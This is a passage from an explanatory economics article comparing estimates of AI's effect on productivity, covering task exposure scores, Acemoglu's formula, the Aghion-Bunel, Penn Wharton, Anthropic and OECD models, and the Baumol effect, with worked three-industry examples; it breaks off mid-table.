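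Modellers can easily count adoption twice. The half-weight in β already allows for the cost of building extra software, so multiplying β by an adoption rate that reflects the same cost discounts the tasks that need this software twice. The problem is worse with Anthropic's scores, which start from tasks that people already use Claude for. Using ζ with a realistic adoption rate avoids the double counting, but the modeller then needs to know how adoption differs between tasks that need new software and tasks that don't.

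Wages may also change. Steele and Cruz cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who find that pay falls when automation removes the expert parts of a job, because more people can do it, and rises when automation removes the simpler parts, because fewer people qualify. Two accounting firms with identical exposure scores could therefore charge quite different prices.

### Do exposed industries grow faster?

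If the scores measure something real, productivity should rise faster in exposed industries once firms start to use AI. Pabilonia, Meyer and Sveikauskas of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tested this on 59 American industries in *AI Exposure and Industry Productivity Growth*. They combined the human β scores with each industry's mix of occupations in 2021. Labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew much faster from 2021 to 2024 in the more exposed industries. Exposure was also positively related to total factor productivity growth, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

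The weaker result matters more here, because the chain above describes an industry that needs fewer inputs for the same output. Output per hour also rises when a firm buys its staff better computers, and the exposed industries did a lot of that. An industry with a score of 0.5 increased its information-processing equipment by about 7 percentage points more than one with a score of 0.2. Some of this spending may well have been on AI. *Productivity and Super Intelligence*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics guide to its data, explains that the statistics capture AI only implicitly, as part of software investment. Part of AI's effect could therefore be counted as a contribution of capital instead of as higher TFP, although the data would look the same for an industry that bought ordinary software.

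Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis report a much stronger result in a ProMarket article. They use administrative records for over 95% of American employers from 2017 to 2024 and find large gains in output, employment and wages in sectors more exposed to generative AI. They estimate that output is 7% higher where exposure is one standard deviation greater.

That is hard to reconcile with the chain. Even business services, with a third of its wages exposed, had a direct saving of only 1.24%, and the example assumed more adoption than most industries had reached by 2024. Output can rise by more than costs fall if customers respond strongly to lower prices, but a gap this wide needs another explanation as well. The gains also began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Johnston and Makridis point to earlier AI tools for businesses. Remote work is at least as plausible, since it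 spread at about that time and in much the same jobs. Steele and Cruz cite a four-country study that found a correlation of 0.7 between whether a job can be done remotely and whether generative AI can do it. Johnston and Makridis control for national changes in each industry, but this removes only part of the problem, because in states where an industry employs more exposed office staff, more of its staff could also work from home.

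Measures of actual adoption support a more cautious view. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Kansas City Fed economists Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) combine quarterly productivity data with a Census survey that asks firms whether they use AI. They find that industries with more AI users had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explains little of the rise in national productivity growth since late 2022. A few industries account for most of that rise.

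Exposure also predicts how much countries use AI. Murugan and colleagues find that a national exposure score 0.10 higher is associated with twelve times as much Claude use per person. But the share of white-collar workers alone explains 91% of the variation in national exposure, so this result mostly shows that countries with more office workers use Claude more.

### Two occupations with the same average

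Suppose AI moderately speeds up everything a customer service agent does, while for a sales manager it only takes over expense reports, but does so completely. The two occupations can have the same average exposure, but the manager can shift the freed time to tasks that AI doesn't affect.

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested whether this difference matters. They searched American résumés from 2010 to 2023 for people who were implementing AI at their firms and noted what the AI was used for. They then compared the wording of those uses with the tasks of every occupation to measure the average exposure of each occupation in each firm and how that exposure was spread across tasks.

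A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14%. The same increase in the spread of exposure, with the average held constant, raised that share by about 8%. Firms that adopt AI might have been growing anyway, so the researchers predicted each firm's adoption from AI hiring at the other companies it usually recruits from. This method gave larger estimates than simple correlations did, but it assumes that a firm's recruiting patterns are unrelated to how much it stands to gain from AI.

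Overall employment changed little because firms that used AI also grew. The most exposed occupations gained slightly as a share of all jobs because they are common in the firms that adopted AI. An average score can therefore be adequate for estimating an industry's cost saving but a poor guide to which of its workers will lose their jobs. Nearly all the AI in the study predates ChatGPT, and a tool that can do most of an occupation's tasks would leave its workers with fewer other tasks to shift to.

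### What the scores leave out

The 2023 rubric counts a task as exposed only if AI saves time. If a radiologist using AI spends as long as before on each scan but misses fewer tumours, the task is rated E0. The rubric leaves out better products and services, which may account for much of the value of AI in medicine and research. Price statistics often miss these improvements too.

The rubric also reduces reliability to a yes-or-no judgment of whether AI can match the usual quality. It leaves out how often AI fails and how long the failures take to find. If AI drafts a contract in a tenth of the time but a lawyer has to check every clause, the firm may save very little. Lund and colleagues contrast the ratings with a 2025 test on real freelance projects, in which the best AI agents completed only 2.5% acceptably. The ratings and the test measure different things, since AI can speed up a project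 that it can't finish alone, and agents have improved a great deal since the test.

Averaging exposure across tasks also ignores how the tasks fit together. Suppose handling an insurance claim takes six steps, and AI can do three of them. If those three are consecutive, an employee hands the file to the AI and gets it back once. If they alternate with human steps, someone has to hand it over and check it three times, yet the exposure score is the same. Mert Demirer and colleagues, whose work Lund and colleagues summarise, build a model in which AI takes over unbroken runs of steps and firms regroup the remaining steps into new jobs. A single unexposed step, or weak link, can also hold up all the others.

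Exposure scores leave out new tasks, because raters can only score tasks that O\*NET lists. O\*NET has had twelve quarterly updates since 2023, but it still has no separate category for people who label data for AI companies. If AI creates a new kind of work, that work can't be scored until statisticians add it.

Scores made for the United States may not suit other countries either. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model judge whether existing technology, including robots and ordinary software, could feasibly automate each task in 124 countries. In low-income countries, 43% of all tasks counted as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7% in high-income countries. For example, a clinic that keeps its records on paper can't gain much from software that reads digital files. The local scores predicted firms' use of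 technology better than fixed industry scores did in 11 of 12 countries. Combining American scores with Kenya's input-output table would therefore probably exaggerate the shock.

### Old scores and new models

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. The length doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The tasks are mostly software work, so progress may be slower elsewhere, but exposure scores from 2023 were clearly based on a very different technology.

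Nobody can convert METR's hours directly into exposure, because O\*NET doesn't record how long its tasks take. The wording of the 2023 rubric is a more direct guide to what has changed. Its examples of extra software include tools that summarise documents of more than 2,000 words or look up recent facts online. Ordinary chatbots now do both, so a task that needed only one of these tools has moved from E2 to E1, and its weight in β should double from 0.5 to 1.

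*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that the validity of such scores "decays rapidly" and that researchers should recheck them periodically. Rechecking is difficult because the scores also depend on the method used. Mouchel and colleagues used a rubric for much more capable AI, but average exposure across occupations fell from 0.35 in the 2023 scores to 0.30 in their simple average and 0.25 in the version fitted to Claude use. The same seven models gave tasks an average score of 0.31 with the articles, the workplace details and the instruction to break each task into steps, and 0.47 without them. This difference is larger than either drop from the 2023 scores.

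Replacing the old scores with new ones therefore changes the raters, the instructions and the AI being assessed at once. To isolate progress in AI, a forecaster would have to compare releases that use the same raters and rubric. The MIT index should eventually allow this, since its designers plan dated releases and will rate a task again only when the evidence about it changes. For now, most industry forecasts still use the 2023 scores. A forecaster who keeps those scores fixed for ten years assumes that more firms will adopt AI but that it won't become able to do more tasks.

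## Acemoglu's estimate: aggregate gains from shares and savings

In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would raise American productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu thought this far too high. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. His calculation multiplies four numbers and needs no input-output table.

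### From tasks to GDP

In the model, producing the economy's output takes many tasks, and firms assign each one to workers or machines. AI can raise productivity by taking over tasks from workers, helping workers with the tasks they keep, making machines better at tasks they already do, or creating new tasks. Acemoglu's estimate includes only the first two.

A version of Hulten's theorem then applies to tasks instead of industries. A task's weight is what firms spend on it as a share of GDP. If a task costs 1% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy can produce everything it did before and have resources worth 0.1% of GDP left over. It doesn't matter whether software replaces the worker or the worker just finishes sooner, as long as the saving is the same. So

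TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks.

Each of these two terms is itself the product of two numbers, which gives

20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66%.

The 20% is the share of American work, weighted by wages, that is exposed to AI. It comes from another set of ratings, for which Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4 to estimate how much of each task AI could do.

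Firms won't use AI for all of this work, because building and running a system can cost more than the wages it saves. The 23% is the share where using AI would save money. Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated it for computer vision (software that interprets images), and Acemoglu applies it to AI in general.

The 27% saving on labour is the average of the results from two experiments. One found a 40% gain for professionals who wrote with ChatGPT, and the other a 14% gain for customer service agents with an AI assistant.

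Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the last step is to multiply by labour's share of that cost, adjusted for which industries are most exposed. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* (2026), MIT Stone Center's online calculator for such estimates, puts the adjusted share at 53.5%.

Wages for tasks exposed to AI equal 10.7% of GDP. Firms find AI worth using for tasks whose wages equal about 2.5% of GDP, and they save 27% of those wages. The four numbers behind the estimate don't specify a time period, so the ten-year horizon is a separate judgement about how long firms will take to adopt AI where it is profitable.

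GDP would rise by 0.93–1.56%, depending on how much firms invest in response, which is somewhat more than the rise in TFP. Acemoglu points out that this extra investment comes out of consumption, so it doesn't make people better off in the way that higher TFP does.

### Tasks that are hard to learn

The 27% figure comes from two experiments, both on tasks that Acemoglu calls easy to learn. Fixing a bug that makes a program crash would also count as easy. A hard-to-learn task, such as choosing a treatment for a patient with several illnesses, depends heavily on context and has no objective measure of success, so an AI system has to learn it mostly by imitating people.

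Acemoglu estimates that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy, and assumes that AI saves a quarter as much on the others. The estimate then becomes

0.66% × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) = 0.53%.

Acemoglu acknowledges that the one-quarter figure is a guess, but it hardly affects the result. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the estimate would still be just under 0.5%.

### Why the network drops out

The three-industry economy has exposed wages of 32 billion out of a total wage bill of 160 billion, which is 20%. Wages are 64% of its GDP of 250 billion. With the same 23% and 27% as before, the formula gives

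20% × 23% × 27% × 64% = 0.795%.

The production-network method starts from each industry's direct saving and multiplies it by the industry's Domar weight:

0.40 × 1.242% + 0.80 × 0.186% + 0.40 × 0.373% = 0.795%.

The answers have to agree because each industry's sales cancel. An industry's direct saving is the money it saves divided by its sales, so multiplying it by the Domar weight gives the money saved divided by GDP. The sum over all industries is 1.987 billion divided by 250 billion, regardless of which industries buy from which.

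The network does determine which products become cheaper. This table shows the savings in millions of dollars:

| | Business services | Manufacturing | Care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by the industry on its own staff | 1,242 | 373 | 373 | 1,987 |
| Saved by final users on the industry's product | 582 | 750 | 655 | 1,987 |

Well over half of the savings occur in business services, but final users get less than a third of the total savings by buying those services. They get most of the rest through cheaper goods and care.

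If the three industries bought nothing from one another and sold everything to final users, with the same wages and profits, the price of business services would fall by 1.55% instead of 1.46%, manufactured goods by 0.37% instead of 0.68%, and care by 0.53% instead of 0.65%. But GDP would still rise by 0.795%.

Economists therefore can't settle a disagreement about the total by building a better input-output table, at least for small gains in an efficient economy. Those who use the formula can disagree only about the values of its four inputs.

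### Ten times the gain from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, chose different inputs and estimated a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years. Because the inputs multiply, the last column uses logarithms to divide up the gap between the two estimates:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of work | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
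| Share of it where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

The largest difference is also the least well supported. The 60% comes from a study that scores jobs by the abilities they require instead of by their tasks. A job can depend heavily on abilities that AI shares and still include much work that AI can't do, so the figure probably overstates the exposed share of work. Aghion and Bunel also have to assume that the exposed work accounts for a similar share of GDP.

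They have a much stronger case for the 50%. Keeping the share of exposed work for which AI is cost-effective at 23% for a decade means assuming that AI won't get any cheaper relative to wages. Svanberg and colleagues projected that the share would reach around 50% after ten years if computing costs kept falling by about 22% a year, and about 80% if costs halved every year. Changing only the share from 23% to 50% raises the 0.66% to 1.4%. Acemoglu also tried allowing for cheaper processors and got only about 0.9%, which implies that AI would be cost-effective for roughly 31% of exposed work.

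To estimate the saving on labour, Aghion and Bunel add an experiment in which programmers gained 56%. Acemoglu left this experiment out of the main estimate because its result is less likely to apply widely. Aghion and Bunel also raise the customer service figure from 14% to 25%, since the agents' gains grew over the first few months. They take labour's share from Acemoglu's own work, evidently an earlier draft.

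Their estimate ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, using the lowest and highest inputs they consider reasonable. They also made estimates without the formula, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. If AI matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points a year. If it matched the effect of digital technology in the United States around 2000, the rise would be 0.8 points. In making this comparison, they assume that AI will rank with the most successful technologies of the past century.

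The MIT Stone Center calculator also includes three scenarios by Anton Korinek and colleagues, whose inputs give TFP gains of 0.7% to 13.4% by 2030.

### Estimates from Penn Wharton and Anthropic

Economists can reach different estimates of exposure even when they use the same ratings. Arnon (2025) uses the ratings behind Acemoglu's 20% estimate but gets 40% in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.

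GPT-4 had put each task into one of five categories, according to whether AI could do none of it, less than half, 50–90%, 90–99% or all of it. Eloundou and colleagues scored these categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read the scores as percentages, so he took AI to be able to do exactly half of a task in the 50–90% category, which missed his threshold of more than half. Arnon counts such tasks as 70% exposed. Arnon's reading follows the original definitions, and if it is right, Acemoglu's estimate should double to 1.3% even with the other three inputs unchanged.

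Arnon adds a timetable based on how quickly workplaces adopted personal computers, the internet and cloud computing. The saving on labour grows from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and AI gradually becomes cost-effective for more of the exposed work. TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would be without AI, and 3.7% higher by 2075. The boost to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points a year in the early 2030s, then fades to a little under 0.04 points. This remaining boost is permanent because the most exposed industries, which already have faster productivity growth, become a larger part of the economy. If their products complement everything else, though, their share would shrink, and the long-run effect on growth could become negative.

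In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who work at Anthropic, instead estimated the savings from 100,000 conversations between Claude and its users. They had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional alone and how long it took with Claude. The average estimated time saving was about 80%. They matched the conversations to O\*NET tasks, assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear, and added up the results using Hulten's theorem. They estimated that labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year and TFP growth by about 1.1 points. Over ten years, the TFP gain is about sixteen times Acemoglu's estimate.

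Anthropic presents this as an exercise, not a forecast. The exercise assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years but that the models never improve.

Most of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate comes from the saving per task. A worker who saves 80% of the time is five times as fast. For the total to reach 1.8 points a year, the tasks that speed up this much need to make up only about 11% of working time (weighted by wages), compared with a share of 4.6% in Acemoglu's estimate. But the method implicitly assumes that people spend as many hours as before on the faster tasks and get five times as much of them done, whereas a teacher, for example, needs only one plan for each lesson. If workers instead used the time they saved to increase all their tasks by the same proportion, output would rise by about 10% over the decade instead of nearly 20%.

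In January 2026 Anthropic revised the estimate to account for such bottlenecks. The gain falls from 1.8 percentage points to 0.7–0.9 if the elasticity of substitution between the tasks of an occupation is 0.5. Accounting instead for conversations in which Claude failed reduces the 1.8 points to 1.0–1.2, and making both corrections reduces it to 0.6–0.8.

The 80% is also uncertain. Claude has no data on how long users spend checking and correcting its work after a conversation ends, and people tend to bring it the tasks it does well. In a test on 1,000 software tasks, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the time developers actually took, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates.

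Productivity data can't yet show which estimate is closest. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Arnon puts AI's contribution in 2025 at 0.01 points. These small effects fit Acemoglu's estimate, but they also fit much larger gains that arrive late.

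### Old tools and larger savings

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to using results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a ten-year forecast. In 2018, few people listing the jobs exposed to AI would have included graphic design or creative writing, but a few years later both were near the top of such lists.

Acemoglu has a partial answer. The exposure ratings already include expected improvements, such as software built on top of language models. Adding the larger gain from the programming experiment also raises the estimate only to about 0.9%. But the raters could include only improvements they could imagine in 2023, well before AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. When AI does a whole task with little supervision, the labour saving is likely to be far more than 27%.

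Larger savings also make the formula itself less reliable. Suppose, as in Acemoglu's estimate, that firms use AI for work that costs 2.5% of GDP. The table shows how much GDP would rise if workers could move freely between tasks:

| Elasticity of substitution between this work and everything else | AI saves 27% of its cost | AI saves 90% of its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
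| 1 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 22% |

The elasticity hardly affects the result when the saving is 27%, so Hulten's theorem is a reasonable shortcut for Acemoglu's inputs. When the saving is 90%, the result can vary almost tenfold depending on the elasticity. Someone who thinks 27% is much too low can't simply put a larger number into the formula, because the result would then depend mostly on the elasticity, which the formula leaves out.

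### Markups and other distortions

Hulten's theorem also requires an efficient economy. In 2020 Baqaee and Farhi published a version for economies with markups, taxes and other distortions, in which a productivity gain affects GDP in two ways. The direct effect is calculated with weights based on input costs rather than selling prices. The gain also affects GDP by moving workers and capital between firms that are too large and firms that are too small.

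To see the direct effect in the three-industry economy, suppose 25 billion of the 50 billion in manufacturing profits is a markup over costs. Business services then equal 23% of manufacturers' costs but only 20% of their sales. If the percentage markup and spending shares don't change, the savings from AI raise GDP by 0.88% instead of 0.795%. The markup keeps manufacturing too small, so cheaper inputs there add more to GDP than their prices suggest. The total gain now depends on the network, specifically on how much manufacturers buy from business services.

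The second effect could be much larger. Removing markups would raise TFP by an estimated 20%. If AI improved allocation enough to bring a thirtieth of that gain, it would add as much as Acemoglu's entire estimate. If it worsened allocation by the same amount, it would cancel the gain he estimates. Such changes in allocation are common. Baqaee and Farhi attribute about half of measured American TFP growth from 1997 to 2015 to better allocation, because high-markup firms, which had been too small, grew.

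Nobody knows whether AI will help small firms compete with large ones or mostly benefit companies that have the data and staff to use it well. Aghion and Bunel worry that the few large firms that dominate AI's supply chain could keep out new rivals. High prices for AI would lower the 23% by making AI cost-effective for less of the exposed work. They would not reduce the total gain directly, because the suppliers' profits are part of GDP.

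### New products and faster research

The two channels that Acemoglu leaves out could also be important. One is AI that improves what machines already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that much of the growth in the second industrial revolution came from improvements of this kind, such as electricity, machine tools and cheaper steel. Acemoglu leaves this channel out on the grounds that generative AI affects different tasks from the ones that robots and earlier software took over. According to the essay, however, the technology behind language models is already used in robots, self-driving cars and card fraud detection.

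The other channel is new tasks and products. Acemoglu accepts that these could bring significant gains but warns that some new products may do harm. One study found that social media brings in about $53 per user each month but leaves people worse off by the equivalent of $19. Acemoglu uses these figures to show how AI could raise measured GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by 0.72%. The 0.72% is 2% multiplied by 19/53, so the example treats the whole 2% as harmful activity. It shows that a rise in GDP can be a misleading sign of welfare, but it isn't evidence that most new products will be harmful. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu says that generative AI could bring bigger gains if people used it better, but that the industry isn't focusing on this.

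Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London accounts for some of what the formula omits by treating AI as an innovation that leads to more investment in software, data and research. His central estimate, according to a talk abstract from the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery, is up to 1 percentage point of extra labour productivity growth a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

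The largest disagreement is about scientific research. Acemoglu thinks AI is unlikely to transform it within ten years. Aghion and Bunel think their own estimate may be a lower bound because it leaves research out. They argue that cheaper production raises growth only until every firm has adopted AI, whereas a faster flow of ideas could raise it permanently. They don't estimate the size of this effect, and they note that laboratories still have to test the millions of new materials that AI can propose.

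The formula can't include such discoveries because it values an improvement by what firms already spend on the work. If AI halves the time a drug company's chemists spend writing reports, the formula counts the saving in proportion to their wages. It still counts only their time if AI helps them find a cure for a previously untreatable disease.

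## The OECD's 65-industry model: spillovers and uneven progress

Acemoglu's formula gives one figure for the whole economy. Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD apply a similar formula to each industry, then add up the results with a production-network model. In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), they estimate that AI could raise American TFP growth by 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year over ten years, roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's estimate. The 2026 version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, covers 65 American industries and puts the gain at up to 0.9 points.

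The OECD's model divides the total gain into three effects. The direct effect is each industry's own gain, weighted by its share of value added. The input-output multiplier is the additional gain from cheaper purchased inputs. The Baumol effect is a loss that arises if the industries that improve fastest shrink as a share of GDP.

### From experiments to industries

For each industry, the calculation is

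TFP gain over ten years = gain on exposed tasks × exposed share of tasks × adoption.

The model uses a gain of 30% on exposed tasks. The article's *Supplemental Appendix* lists seven experiments with an average gain of 37%, or 31% without the three on programming. These averages mix time savings with increases in output per hour. A writer who needs 40% less time per document can write 67% more documents per hour, but the average counts this result as 40%. When Filippucci and colleagues convert all the results to output per hour, the averages rise to 57% and 41%. Using 41% instead of 30% would raise every industry's gain by more than a third.

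All seven experiments tested tools that existed by the end of 2023, and the main scenarios keep the 30% fixed for a decade. Like Acemoglu's estimate, these scenarios leave out newer models that save more time on each task.

The exposure scores come from Eloundou and colleagues. The baseline score is β, and the score for "expanded capabilities" is ζ, which gives full weight to tasks that need extra software. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* that AI could speed up 50% to 80% of tasks in finance, information technology and professional services, depending on the score used, and about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction.

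Adoption after ten years is either 23%, following the path of electricity, or 40%, following that of computers and the internet. With 80% exposure and 40% adoption, an industry gains 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40, or 9.6%. But *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024), a column by the same three economists, reports gains of 15–20% in the most exposed industries and 1–2% in farming, fishing and mining. The larger gains require adoption of 60–80%, so they must come from the scenario in which knowledge-intensive industries adopt AI faster than the rest.

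### Five scenarios

In the table, "flexible" means that the elasticity of substitution between the products of different industries is close to 1 and that workers and capital can move between industries. "Rigid" means that the elasticity is very low and that workers and capital can't move.

| Scenario | Gain on exposed tasks | Exposure | Adoption | Economy | Extra TFP growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
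| 1. Low adoption | 30% | Baseline | 23% | Flexible | 0.25 |
| 2. High adoption, expanded capabilities | 30% | Expanded | 40% | Flexible | About 0.6 |
| 3. Same as 2, but uneven | 30% | Expanded | 40% on average, higher in knowledge-intensive industries | Rigid | Between 0.25 and 0.6 |
| 4. Very large gains in a few industries | 100% in the most exposed, 14% elsewhere | Baseline | 40% | Rigid | A third less than without the Baumol effect |
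| 5. AI combined with robots | 30% | Expanded, plus physical tasks | 40% | Rigid | More than 0.6 |

Higher adoption explains nearly two-thirds of the difference between the first two scenarios, and wider exposure explains the rest. The low estimate is probably a little too low even on its own assumptions, because β and the 23% adoption rate both discount tasks that need extra software.

Scenario 4 imitates the computer boom of 1995–2005, when a few industries improved enormously, but descriptions of it differ. In the column, TFP doubles in the four most exposed industries. In slides from a 2025 talk, also called *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) assume that productivity doubles only on the exposed tasks of three industries. With half of tasks exposed and 40% adoption, that would raise an industry's TFP by only 20%.

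In scenario 5, farming and construction gain as well as finance, so there is no Baumol effect even though the economy is rigid.

Some of the OECD's figures refer to TFP and others to labour productivity, so they are easy to misread. Filippucci and colleagues multiply TFP growth by 1.5 to allow for the extra investment that follows, so the 2024 range of 0.25 to 0.6 points becomes 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. The 0.9 points in the 2026 article refers to TFP growth and would be about 1.35 points of labour productivity growth.

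The rise from 0.6 to 0.9 seems to come mainly from faster adoption. The 2025 study of the G7 added a scenario in which AI spreads as quickly as mobile phones did and reaches about 60% adoption in the leading countries by 2034. That scenario gives the United States up to 1.3 points of extra labour productivity growth a year. Dividing by 1.5 gives almost 0.9 points of TFP growth, the same as in the 2026 article.

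Across the three adoption scenarios in the G7 study, AI raises annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points in the United States and Britain, and by 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. The five most exposed industries produce about a quarter of GDP in the United States and 23% in Britain, compared with around 15% in Italy, Japan and Germany. Firms in Italy and Japan are also projected to adopt AI more slowly. Japan and Britain had no comparable survey of firms, so the researchers estimated current adoption there from digital infrastructure, skills and the mix of industries. Part of Japan's lower gain therefore reflects an estimate of how many firms use AI.

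### Where the multiplier comes from

In the three-industry economy, firms save an average of 6.21% on exposed work, which is a third of the work in business services and 12% in manufacturing and care. But which costs does the saving apply to? In an experiment, a worker simply finishes sooner. The modeller has to decide whether the firm then saves only wages, or also equipment, or also materials:

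| The saving applies to | Exposed costs, billions | Saving, billions | Rise in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 32.0 | 1.99 | 0.8% |
| All value added (wages and profits) | 47.1 | 2.92 | 1.2% |
| All inputs, including purchases from other producers | 69.3 | 4.31 | 1.7% |

Like Acemoglu's estimate, a calculation by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek uses wages. Jonathan Haskel explains it in a blog post, *AI and productivity* (2025). They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that these workers' wages are 60% of GDP, so output rises by 18%.

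The OECD's model makes the last assumption in the table. In the equations in Filippucci and colleagues' slides, an industry's productivity multiplies all its inputs, including what it buys from other industries. A 5% productivity gain therefore means 5% more output from the same staff, buildings and materials.

For the three-industry economy, this method would give a direct effect of 1.2% and a multiplier of about 0.55 percentage points. The multiplier equals the saving on purchased inputs. Firms buy inputs worth 150 billion from one another, and the exposed shares cover 22.3 billion of that. Saving 6.21% of 22.3 billion gives 1.38 billion, or 0.55% of GDP. If AI saves only labour and capital, the multiplier is zero and GDP rises by 1.2%. Industries still pass their savings on to one another, but that doesn't change the total.

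The multiplier therefore comes from the choice to apply the task-level gain to all inputs, not from a network benefit that Acemoglu's formula omits.

Filippucci and colleagues justify counting more than wages by arguing, in the G7 study, that a worker who finishes sooner also needs the computer and the office for less time. That is a good argument for including capital and a few purchases, such as rented offices and software subscriptions. It doesn't extend to steel, because a carmaker whose designers use AI still puts the same amount of steel in each car. Yet in the three-industry economy, the assumption implies that manufacturers need 0.75% less of every material because AI speeds up some of their staff's work.

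The 1.2% therefore seems the easiest to defend, at least over a period long enough for firms to give up the offices and equipment they no longer need. If the OECD's multiplier were as large relative to its direct effect as it is here, removing it would reduce the estimate from 0.6 to about 0.4 points a year.

The same choice explains much of the gap between the OECD's and Acemoglu's estimates. Scenario 1 has the same 23% adoption rate as Acemoglu's estimate and a similar task-level gain, but its increase in TFP is nearly four times as large. Acemoglu multiplies by labour's share of costs, 53.5%. The OECD doesn't, and this alone almost doubles its result. Most of the remaining gap comes from the multiplier and from higher exposure scores.

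*GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers* (Kuusi, 2025) models Finland's economy and counts the task-level gain only in proportion to what an industry spends on labour, or on labour and capital. With adoption similar to Acemoglu's, AI adds 0.14 percentage points a year to Finland's GDP growth, twice Acemoglu's 0.07 points of TFP growth. But in this model labour productivity grows 1.75 to 1.94 times as fast as TFP because firms invest more. Dividing 0.14 by these figures gives 0.07 to 0.08 points of TFP growth, almost the same as Acemoglu's estimate. Kuusi reports significant multiplier effects between industries, yet the total is close to what a formula with no network gives.

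### The Baumol effect in an economy with two industries

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that growth slows when an economy shifts towards activities whose productivity barely rises. A two-industry example is enough to show why.

Suppose software and care each start with half of all spending and half of all workers, use only labour, and sell only to households. AI makes software A times as productive and does nothing for care. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two products and workers can change jobs, GDP relative to its old level is

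(½ A^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1)),

and software's share of spending is the first term in the large bracket divided by the sum of both.

If software's productivity doubles and the elasticity is 0.5, the price of software halves relative to care. People buy less than twice as much software relative to care, so software's share of spending falls from 50% to 41%, and GDP rises by 37%. With an elasticity of 1, the share would have stayed at 50% and GDP would have risen by 41%, so the Baumol effect reduces the GDP gain by four percentage points.

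If software's productivity doubles again, GDP rises by only another 30%, because the improvement now applies to a smaller part of the economy. No matter how productive software becomes, GDP can't exceed four times its original level. Near that limit, almost everyone works in care, which the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones would call "essential and yet hard to improve".

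The next table compares this doubling with gains closer to the OECD's, 15% in software and 2% in care. It shows the rise in GDP in per cent:

| Elasticity of substitution | Software doubles, workers move | Software doubles, workers stay | 15% and 2% gains, workers move | 15% and 2% gains, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 33 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 8 | 8.1 | 6.6 |

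With the smaller gains, the Baumol effect is negligible unless the elasticity is very low and workers cannot move. In the 2026 article, Filippucci and colleagues likewise find that the effect remains small if either the elasticity is high enough or labour and capital can move freely. Many workers change industries over a decade, so the rigid economy of scenarios 3 to 5 is best read as a pessimistic limit. But the small drag also depends on modest gains. When one industry doubles its productivity and the other stands still, the loss can be very large.

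### Why keeping workers in fast-improving industries doesn't help

In the table above, growth is slower when workers can't change industries, even though this stops them from leaving the industries that are improving most. Economists often measure the Baumol effect by how many workers move from fast-growing to slow-growing industries, and by that measure a ban on moving would eliminate the effect even though it slows growth.

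The appendix by Filippucci and colleagues resolves the puzzle by splitting growth in output per worker into three parts. One is the productivity growth within each industry, at the old prices and shares of GDP. Another is the effect of workers moving between industries. The last is the effect of changes in relative prices, which the usual calculation leaves out. These are the results, in percentage points, when software's productivity doubles and the elasticity is 0.5:

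| | Workers move | Workers stay |
|---|---|---|
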